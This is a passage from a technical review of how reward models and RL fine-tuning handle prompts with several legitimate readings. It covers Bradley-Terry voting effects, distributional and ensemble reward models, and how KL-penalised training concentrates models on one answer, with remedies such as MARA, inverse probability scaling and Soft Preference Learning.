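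The number of readings matters too. If a query has three readings with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and C is still worth 0.7 to everyone, then C beats each of the other answers head to head. Its Borda count is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the most popular single-reading answer. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises, while critics of the rule complain that it favours bland ones. So Bradley-Terry training does not inherently disfavour answers that cover several readings, but it does when one reading has a clear majority and the labellers who hold it prefer their own answer. The AmbigQA questions that Su and Cardie examined had more than four readings on average, so many of them may have no majority reading.

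With two readings, comparing some pairs of answers more often than others doesn't affect A's lead over C, because A and C do equally well against B. With three readings, it can decide the result. If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, C ties with the majority's answer when all pairs are compared equally often. Adding a near-copy of a minority answer to the candidates puts C ahead, while adding a near-copy of the majority's answer puts the majority's answer ahead. Halpern and colleagues warn that this happens easily with language models, because a model that already tends to give one answer produces many paraphrases of it.

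Real reward models depart from the theorem's assumptions more than any of these variations do, because they are trained on few comparisons per prompt and have to generalise from other prompts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, training ranks an answer first when it wins a majority against each of the others. For the film query, that answer is still A. But a reward model might also learn to score answers that cover several readings higher or lower in general, depending on how such answers fared elsewhere in the data.

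### Labellers prefer familiar text

Hidden context is not the only way that labelling can favour one reading. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar and predictable, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model's probability for it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, labellers give extra credit to text that the base model finds probable.

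To measure $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, and checked whether the response to which a base model gave the higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

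The first test is better evidence, because the winning responses in the second may have been more correct. But even two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness. Clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the measured "bias" could be good judgement. The coefficient comes from the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so putting 0.57 into the formula would give the wrong size of effect for the film query.

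The bias still matters for readings because it can break ties. If most database queries on the web apply a final condition to everything before it, A will look more normal than B. A labeller who is sure the condition applies only to thrillers will reject A anyway, but a hurried labeller with no reading in mind may pick it because it looks right. More data doesn't help, since each new label carries the same bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) lists both typicality bias and Borda averaging among the effects that persist however large the preference dataset becomes.

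Models now do much of the labelling, so it matters whether they share this typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training, testing them as both writers and judges of short stories. Their writing became clearly more predictable, but their preference for the more predictable of two stories barely changed. The data rule out an increase of more than about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most. This suggests that post-training adds little typicality bias to small model judges. It does not show that they have none, and results for stories may not apply to database queries. Post-training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

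### Two readings can produce the same votes as careless labelling

A better reward would have to detect when a split vote reflects two legitimate answers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides variation in labels into noise, which is unwanted and has causes such as inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from the labellers' own beliefs and experiences. Developers should remove the noise and keep the signal. The disagreement caused by an underspecified prompt is signal, even though the prompt resembles an unclear guideline, because real users will disagree in the same way.

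Vote shares alone can't separate the two. If every labeller had the both-genres reading and ranked A first, then C, then B, but clicked the wrong button 40% of the time, A would beat B, A would beat C, and C would beat B, each with 60% of the votes, exactly as in the table above. Yet the model should always give A in this population, whereas it should give C in the original one. A 40% error rate is absurd, but a 5% error rate is plausible and would look the same as a reading held by 5% of users.

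Knowing which labeller made which choice would help distinguish two readings from random mistakes. If there are two readings, the 40% of labellers who pick B over A also pick B over C, whereas if the mistakes are independent, only 16% would make both choices. Few datasets have one person judge several answers to the same prompt, but collecting such judgments would be cheap compared with training a model.

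### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the score as normally distributed. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

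where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiments. Both train on ordinary comparisons. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between labellers, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it need not shrink as data accumulates.

The method also gives a test for hidden context across a whole dataset, the share of variance explained:

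$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within a response}}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means the text of the responses explains nearly all the variation in scores, and a low value means something outside the text also affects the scores. With the true values for the film query, $r^2$ would be 0.09, because almost all the variation comes from the user's reading.

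The main experiment is from 2023 and used Llama-2-7B, so its numbers are dated, but it is still a clear demonstration. Some labellers in the dataset had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. At first the reward models could predict the objective from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data with the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The version with ten scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions $r^2$ was lowest on the mixture, so the test detects mixed objectives, but its values are comparable only within the same method.

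The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also tried a cautious rule that scores each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
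|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made results slightly worse on its own. When the researchers used the spread to score responses more cautiously, they removed about half of the standard model's failures in the best case, but lowered helpfulness by two points. These figures describe only the reward models, because the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

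In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues later applied the idea to ordinary disagreement. They found that standard reward models clearly favor one response even when annotators disagree. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the chosen response 1.57 points higher than the other where annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points higher where they strongly diverged. Their distributional models, which used every annotator's label, were better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper does not show that the models can identify why people disagreed, and most of the disagreement in the data concerned style.

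Distributional preference learning can't separate readings from noise, because Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count noisy decisions as one kind of hidden context. A careless click and a second reading both widen the spread of scores. The method may also assign that spread to the wrong answer. For the film query, the true values fit the votes perfectly: A and B are each worth 1 or 0, and C is always worth 0.7. But another set of scores fits equally well. A always scores 3, B scores 5 with 40% probability and otherwise 1, and C scores 4 with 40% probability and otherwise 2. A is the safe answer in this second fit, so a cautious rule would choose it. Evidence from other prompts may favour one of the two fits.

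If the model does find the correct spread, the cautious rule chooses C, because A is worthless to 40% of users. It would also choose C if only 5% of users meant thrillers only, although A would then average 0.95 and C only 0.7. Under 1st-percentile scoring, a response gets a low score if it fails on any reading held by more than 1% of users. This makes sense for instructions on making a weapon but not for a list of films. The developer has to choose the level of caution based on how much harm a wrong reading could do. The model could also ask a question when the spread is wide, which seems a better use of the spread when the disagreement comes from different readings.

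### Ensembles that match the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several complete reward functions instead of one score with a spread. Each function $r_j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is the total weight of the functions that score $y_1$ higher:

$$\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_j w_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

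The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this prediction matches the share of people who prefer $y_1$. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two. For the film query, two functions are enough to reproduce every percentage in the table. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks A, C, B, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks B, C, A.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt, but about $1/\varepsilon$ functions are enough for an approximate one with error $\varepsilon$. The researchers also prove that an ensemble can drop functions that disagree with most people on most prompts without losing much calibration. A function that follows minority readings on only a few prompts would probably be kept.

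The training method builds the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of votes for each response, not the majority's choice.
2. Calculate the error that remains on each pair.
3. Train another reward model on those errors, starting from the same fine-tuned language model.
4. Add it to the ensemble, recalculate all the weights, and repeat until the error on separate data stops falling.

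The researchers tested this with eight reward models built on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One of the four, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models in place of human annotators. On every dataset, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function, one that always sides with the majority, and improvement tapered off at around six. The functions also ranked responses to new prompts quite differently from each other.

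The comparison favors the ensemble more than it appears to. A function that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16 on every pair in the film query. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities, which for the same query would be 63%, 57% and 57%, with an average squared error of about 0.001. The single score already forecasts votes very well. The researchers argue for judging rewards by their rankings because rankings largely determine what a trained model does. That is reasonable, but it means that an ensemble's benefit has to show up in the models trained on it. To measure diversity, they ranked sampled responses instead of training those models.

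The method also needs several votes per pair, and MultiPref has four. If 60% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen labellers will all agree about 16% of the time, and the data for those pairs will not show the split. Different populations can also produce the same votes, so the researchers do not claim to recover the real groups behind them. For example, an ensemble fitted to the careless labellers described above would give 40% of its weight to a view that nobody holds.

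The researchers suggest training one language model per reward function and using the set in one of three ways, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. For the film query, sampling a model according to its weight again produces the mix of A and B, which serves users worse than always giving A. Choosing the model that matches the user's preference works well, but only after the user has said which reading they mean. Putting both models' answers in one response produces something like C. Neither reward function ranks C first, so it appears only because a later step combines the outputs.

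### Reward models with latent groups

Another family of methods assumes that labellers fall into a few groups with different tastes. Some developers define the groups in advance, and others infer them by clustering people who make similar choices. Halpern and colleagues count PAL, a framework from Chen and colleagues, in this family. In its simplest form, such a model predicts

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, \sigma\big(r_g(x,y_1) - r_g(x,y_2)\big)$$

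where $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$, and $w_g$ is the size of the group or, for a known person, the probability that they belong to it. Unlike the ensembles above, these models use information about who made each choice, so they can exploit the fact that one person's choices hang together.

Recent versions try to work out a new person's preferences quickly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a person's reward function from a few of their choices. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of values and a gate that weights them according to observed characteristics.

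Grouping users is more promising for lasting tastes, such as a preference for short answers, than for readings, which often depend on the occasion rather than the person. Someone may want the budget applied to both genres tonight and only to thrillers next week, and their taste for short answers doesn't help predict which. Halpern and colleagues object to fixed groups in general on similar grounds, because preferences depend heavily on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Groups help with readings only where the reading follows from something stable, such as the country a user lives in.

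The most direct repair is to record the context behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness would be possible if the data recorded which objective lay behind each label. Developers could do the same for readings by asking labellers to write down how they understood the prompt before comparing the answers, and to rate each answer as well as choosing one. A reward model could then learn that one answer is worth 1 under one reading and 0 under the other, while another answer is worth 0.7 under both. This costs more per label, and the developer would still need to estimate how common each reading is among real users, who may not resemble the labellers.

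## How reward maximisation concentrates a model on one answer, and objectives that keep answers spread

When 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores A only slightly higher, which fairly reflects their disagreement. Reinforcement learning can turn that small gap into a model that gives A almost every time. How strongly the model comes to favour A depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how often the model gave each answer before this training.

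### The best possible result of KL-penalised training

Writing out the divergence puts the whole objective of KL-penalised training inside one average:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\Big\{ r(x,y) + \beta \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \Big\}$$

Its solution is the formula that direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

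To see why, solve this for the reward, as DPO does, and substitute the result in $J$. The starting model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best solution. To compare two answers we don't need $Z$, because it cancels in their ratio:

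$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) treats this kind of training as matching an implicit target distribution. It cites a Bayesian interpretation in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is evidence, so setting $\beta$ to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

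### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98%

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the film query. A Bradley-Terry model predicts a 60/40 vote for A when the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The ratio above is then $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times the starting ratio. If the language model starts by giving A and B equally often, it gives A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98.3% of the time.

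Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that when there are two outcomes and a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, the optimum for both reinforcement learning and DPO is $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to between the 10th and 100th power. With an 80/20 vote and $\beta = 0.1$, the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a 51/49 vote, which might reflect only a choice between synonyms, gives the majority's answer 98%.

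These figures also depend on the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Papers define $\beta$ in opposite ways. *TMPO* (2026), on image generators, writes its target with $e^{\beta R}$, so a larger $\beta$ there makes the distribution more concentrated, and its $\beta = 10$ corresponds to 0.1 here.

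Under the same formula, a KL penalty leaves some probability on every answer that started with some, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse. But B keeps only 1.7%, which is of little use to the 40% of users who wanted it. Ten answers from a model in that state would all be identical 84% of the time, so a test like Richter and Papadakis's would usually count it as collapsed.

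With answer C included, concentration does harm only because the reward ranks the wrong answer first. The Bradley-Terry scores from the three-way vote (0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B) give 93% A, 6% C and less than 1% B at $\beta = 0.1$ when all three answers start out equally likely. If the reward were each answer's average usefulness instead, C would get 71% at the same $\beta$ and practically 100% at $\beta = 0.01$.

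### Equal rewards keep the starting proportions

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential term equals one and their ratio does not change. A model that begins at 80% A and 20% B is still at 80/20 at the optimum, for every value of $\beta$. If it begins with 64% A, 16% B and 20% broken queries that score zero, a very small $\beta$ removes the broken queries and divides their share between A and B in proportion, leaving 80/20 again. The ideal objective therefore shifts probability toward answers with higher reward and keeps the existing bias between tied answers, but does not by itself turn a tie into a single answer.

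GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive what happens when two answers earn unequal rewards and when they earn equal ones. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$, the better answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an answer that was equally likely before training. When rewards are equal, they stress that weakening the penalty does not make an initially rare answer more likely. The title's "collapse" covers both cases, so it includes a model that favoured one answer 99 to 1 before training and still does afterwards.

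*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about the inherited part of the problem. It shows that even with a perfect reward model, the trained model won't match people's preferences unless $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. If the film model starts at 60/40, in line with its users, training at $\beta = 1$ counts the preference a second time and moves it to 69/31. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", minority preferences practically vanish.

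Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how uneven real starting models are. The starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is a likely reason, since each extra word multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. Comparing individual responses overstates the imbalance between readings. The probability of the both-genres reading is the sum over every way of writing that answer, so two readings can be equally likely even when any two particular responses are not.

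### Why a forward-KL penalty does not rescue diversity

KL divergence has a direction. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the responses of the model in training. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over those of the starting model, so it grows without limit if the new model drops an answer that the old one gave. Many researchers therefore expected a forward-KL penalty to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

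$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so an 80/20 start again stays at 80/20. For the 60/40 preference with an even start, A's probability is 89% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98.8% at $\beta = 0.01$.

At $\beta = 0.01$, the forward penalty still leaves B with a probability of about 1%, enough to show up in a few hundred samples, whereas the usual penalty leaves it with less than one chance in $10^{17}$. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the forward penalty doesn't guarantee a spread of answers, but the penalty's direction clearly matters at the weak settings people use.

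Other work attributes diversity collapse more directly to reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the penalty's direction a key but neglected factor. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses forward KL to measure the distance to a target built from the rewards within each sampled group, rather than to the starting model. Part of the disagreement comes from GX-Chen and colleagues' assumption that the model is flexible enough to match any target, in which case both directions lead to the same target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that can't match the target exactly. For these models, reverse KL favours a narrow set of responses that are nearly certain to be valid, while forward KL favours covering all valid responses. The paper also cites experiments in which alternatives to reverse KL improved both single-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy.

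### What real training adds

GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In theory, perfect training would reach an optimum that keeps the two numbers in their starting proportions, so it would cause no new collapse. But across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

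Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They treat each outcome as one option with its own adjustable score, and assume that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

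$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because a more common outcome turns up in more samples and so gets more updates. If A and B are the only outcomes and score the same, both advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If the model also sometimes writes a broken query, A and B share the same positive advantage $a$, and the right-hand side becomes $a(p_A - p_B)$. The more common answer's lead then grows, even though both answers get the same reward.

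If a model starts with 48% A, 32% B and 20% broken queries, then under the equation A's share of working queries rises from 60% to about 75% by the time broken queries fall to 1%. The drift then slows because few broken queries are left to correct.

A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions, so it opposes the drift towards one answer and could eventually reverse it. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever regularisation the developer adds. But the penalty's pull is weak when $\beta$ is small, and many recipes for checkable tasks have no KL penalty. Without one, every mix of A and B earns the same reward, and nothing restores an answer that the model has lost.

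When an instruction has two legitimate readings, A and B, training on finite samples makes it likely that the model will lose one of them. A model that gives B 10% of the time produces no B in 43% of groups of eight. If such a group contains seven A responses and one failure, the update makes A more likely but doesn't reinforce B. Other groups contain more B than usual, so these sampling effects cancel out on average, but the proportions of A and B still drift during training. Once B is so rare that it never appears in a sample, rewards can't make it more common again.

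A reading can also become more common because it tends to accompany something the reward measures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how training amplifies traits that the reward does not target. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes sampled in models trained with GRPO, the group-based algorithm. If queries for one reading contain fewer syntax errors, for example, a reward for working code would favour that reading by accident.

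*MaD-RL* (2026) reports that, on larger tasks where a model could write its solutions in several human or programming languages, training on correctness alone changed the mix of languages. On all three datasets, every run with an added reward for an even mix ended closer to even than the best correctness-only run. A correctness reward does not favour an even mix, so the unevenness is partly inherited from the starting model, but the change during training fits Sinha and colleagues' account.

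### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA)

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy follows from the ratio formula. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one gets just enough extra reward to make up for its lower starting probability. For each batch of responses, MARA works as follows:

1. Set a threshold $\tau$ and treat every response with a reward of at least $\tau$ as good.
2. Pick the good response that the starting model finds most probable and call it the anchor, $z$.
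3. Replace the reward of each good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$.
4. Leave all other rewards alone and train as usual.

Suppose that A and B both score 1, the model starts at 80% A and 20% B, and $\beta = 0.1$. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to $1 + 0.1 \ln 4$, about 1.14. At the optimum, the extra 0.14 multiplies B's odds relative to A by four, which offsets A's initial 4-to-1 lead, so both answers end at 50%.

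In many MARA runs on the task of picking 1 or 2, the model learned to give both numbers almost equally often and still got the format right. The results on open-ended questions are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and counted the distinct answers among ten responses to new prompts. The starting model averaged 4.01 and ordinary GRPO averaged 3.96. MARA averaged 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the forward penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.25. MARA's answers also scored higher on a separate reward model, but by one measure they were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

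MARA has two drawbacks for underspecified instructions. First, it equalises probability across responses rather than readings, and uses no information about which responses share a reading. If there are thirty good ways to write answer A and ten to write B, A still gets 75% of the probability. Second, it spreads probability only over answers that the reward accepts. A checker that stores only the both-genres result gives B zero reward, and MARA does not correct this.

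### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of being common by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability:

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}$$

Training treats $p(o)$ as fixed at each step and converges to $p_i = r_i / \sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, samples a group of responses, sorts them by outcome, and estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. A floor $\epsilon$ on that frequency stops rare outcomes from getting very large rewards. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

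If a group contains six copies of answer A and four of answer B, and the checker accepts both, ordinary GRPO makes no update because all ten scores are equal. Dividing each reward by its answer's share of the group gives each A a reward of $1/0.6 = 1.67$ and each B a reward of $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are −0.82 for A and +1.22 for B, and the update makes B more likely. At five of each, the scaled rewards are equal and the updates stop. To hold the model at 60/40, the rewards before scaling would have to be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Bradley-Terry scores can't be used directly as these rewards because they can be negative.

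Sorting by outcome solves the problem MARA has with phrasings. In one demonstration, two destinations on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went to the first almost every time, while the one trained with IPS-GRPO kept reaching both at similar rates.

The method also did well with a language model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles that have a known set of valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model recovered.

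| Method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, so the method beat GRPO at every setting, though sometimes narrowly. Groups of four did worst, probably because four samples give a poor estimate of how common an outcome is.

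For the film query, a program could run the SQL and group answers by the list they return. Grouping wedding toasts by the reading of the instruction they follow would be harder. Errors in the checker also do more harm, because a broken answer that the checker accepts is usually rare, and the scaling multiplies its reward. Sinha and colleagues add that the correction does not apply directly to algorithms such as PPO that learn a separate value estimate.

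### Soft Preference Learning

Developers could also change what the penalty does. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, a KL penalty combines a reward for text that the starting model finds likely with a bonus for entropy, the unpredictability of the model's own output. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

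$H(\pi)$ is the trained model's entropy, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the trained model writes text to which the starting model assigns low probability. The optimum for two outcomes becomes $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers ordinary training. If the starting model gives both outcomes equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A falls from 98.3% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 88% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 60% at $\alpha = 1$. A version of the DPO loss also applies $\alpha$ to the trained model's probabilities and $\beta$ to the starting model's.

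Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried what amounts to $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which in theory matches the reward model's preferences exactly. But almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and an entropy bonus with no pull towards the starting model encourages them. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's output (lower means more natural text) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. They fixed this by giving the entropy bonus only to responses that the starting model finds reasonably likely, and applying a KL penalty to the rest. Their measure of mismatch with the reward model then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, which is still far from a match.

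Slocum and colleagues keep $\beta$ above zero. They trained Mistral-7B models and compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Raising the temperature makes each word less predictable, so errors build up over a long answer and the text soon contains non-words. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature for whole responses and preserves their order of preference.

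The models also attempted each mathematics problem up to 128 times. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems in a grade-school set, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts, and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84.

The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between ordinary training and full proportionality ($\alpha = 1$). Slocum and colleagues suspect the reason is label noise, since raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets. At $\alpha = 1$, a model reproduces careless labels as faithfully as legitimate minority readings, so giving the majority some extra weight helps filter out the careless ones.

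The next table compares A's share at the optimum under each objective when A and B are the only answers. In the first column, the model starts at 50/50 and 60% of labellers prefer A. In the second, it starts at 80/20 and both answers earn equal rewards.

| Objective | 60/40 preference, even start | Equal rewards, 80/20 start |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 80% |
| Forward-KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 89% | 80% |
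| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 60% (with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4) | 50% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 53% |

### A user who sees one answer gains nothing from spread

Most people who type a query see one response. If 60% of them mean A and 40% mean B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while sampling A and B at 60/40 satisfies 52%. MARA's even split satisfies 50%, and the "collapsed" model that gives A 98.3% of the time satisfies 59.7%. Giving B instead of A lowers the chance of being right from 60% to 40%. However many readings there are, a model that can pick only one and knows nothing else about the user should always pick the most common.

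In an early online debate about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model that tended to settle on one answer, one participant argued that a model that thinks a claim is 80% likely should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. Every user then sees the uncertainty in a single response. For the film query, the equivalent is to give C every time, which is worth 0.7. The developer wants concentration in that case, provided that the reward ranks C highest.

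The same participant accepted that spread is sometimes valuable and that ordinary reward training handles it badly, because the reward scores each response without regard to what other copies of the model produce. This matters when an interface shows several samples or a user retries. With two independent samples at 60/40, 76% of users find their list at least once, and with five samples 96% do. A model that always gives A stays at 60% however often it runs. Showing one A and one B would satisfy everyone with two answers, so random spread is a fairly inefficient way to cover the readings.

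Search benefits for a similar reason, as the hard mathematics problems show. *The Choice of Divergence* notes that reward training often raises accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that any of several attempts succeeds. But search needs a way to recognise the right answer. A checker can do this for a sum, but only the user knows which list is right for the film query.

Spread can still help such a user indirectly. Methods like ClarifyGPT work only if both readings appear in their samples, which is far more likely with a 60/40 split than when one answer has 98.3% of the probability. A system could draw many samples without showing them to the user, detect the two readings, and then reply with a question or answer C. Spread also keeps B available for later training to reinforce.

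Finally, a researcher simulating a survey needs the model to reproduce the spread of answers, because a model that always gives the majority's answer would be wrong about 40% of the population.

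## Where in post-training diversity is lost

In theory, reward training can concentrate a model on one answer. But models usually go through supervised fine-tuning first, and they may start to lose variety then. In the most detailed study of the stages so far, one line of models lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning.

### How reinforcement learning got the blame

For language models, "mode collapse" means a loss of variety after post-training. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* lists some symptoms: prose that all sounds alike, models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme, and models that can't produce random numbers. It gives the usual explanation, that the collapse is a side effect of preference learning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

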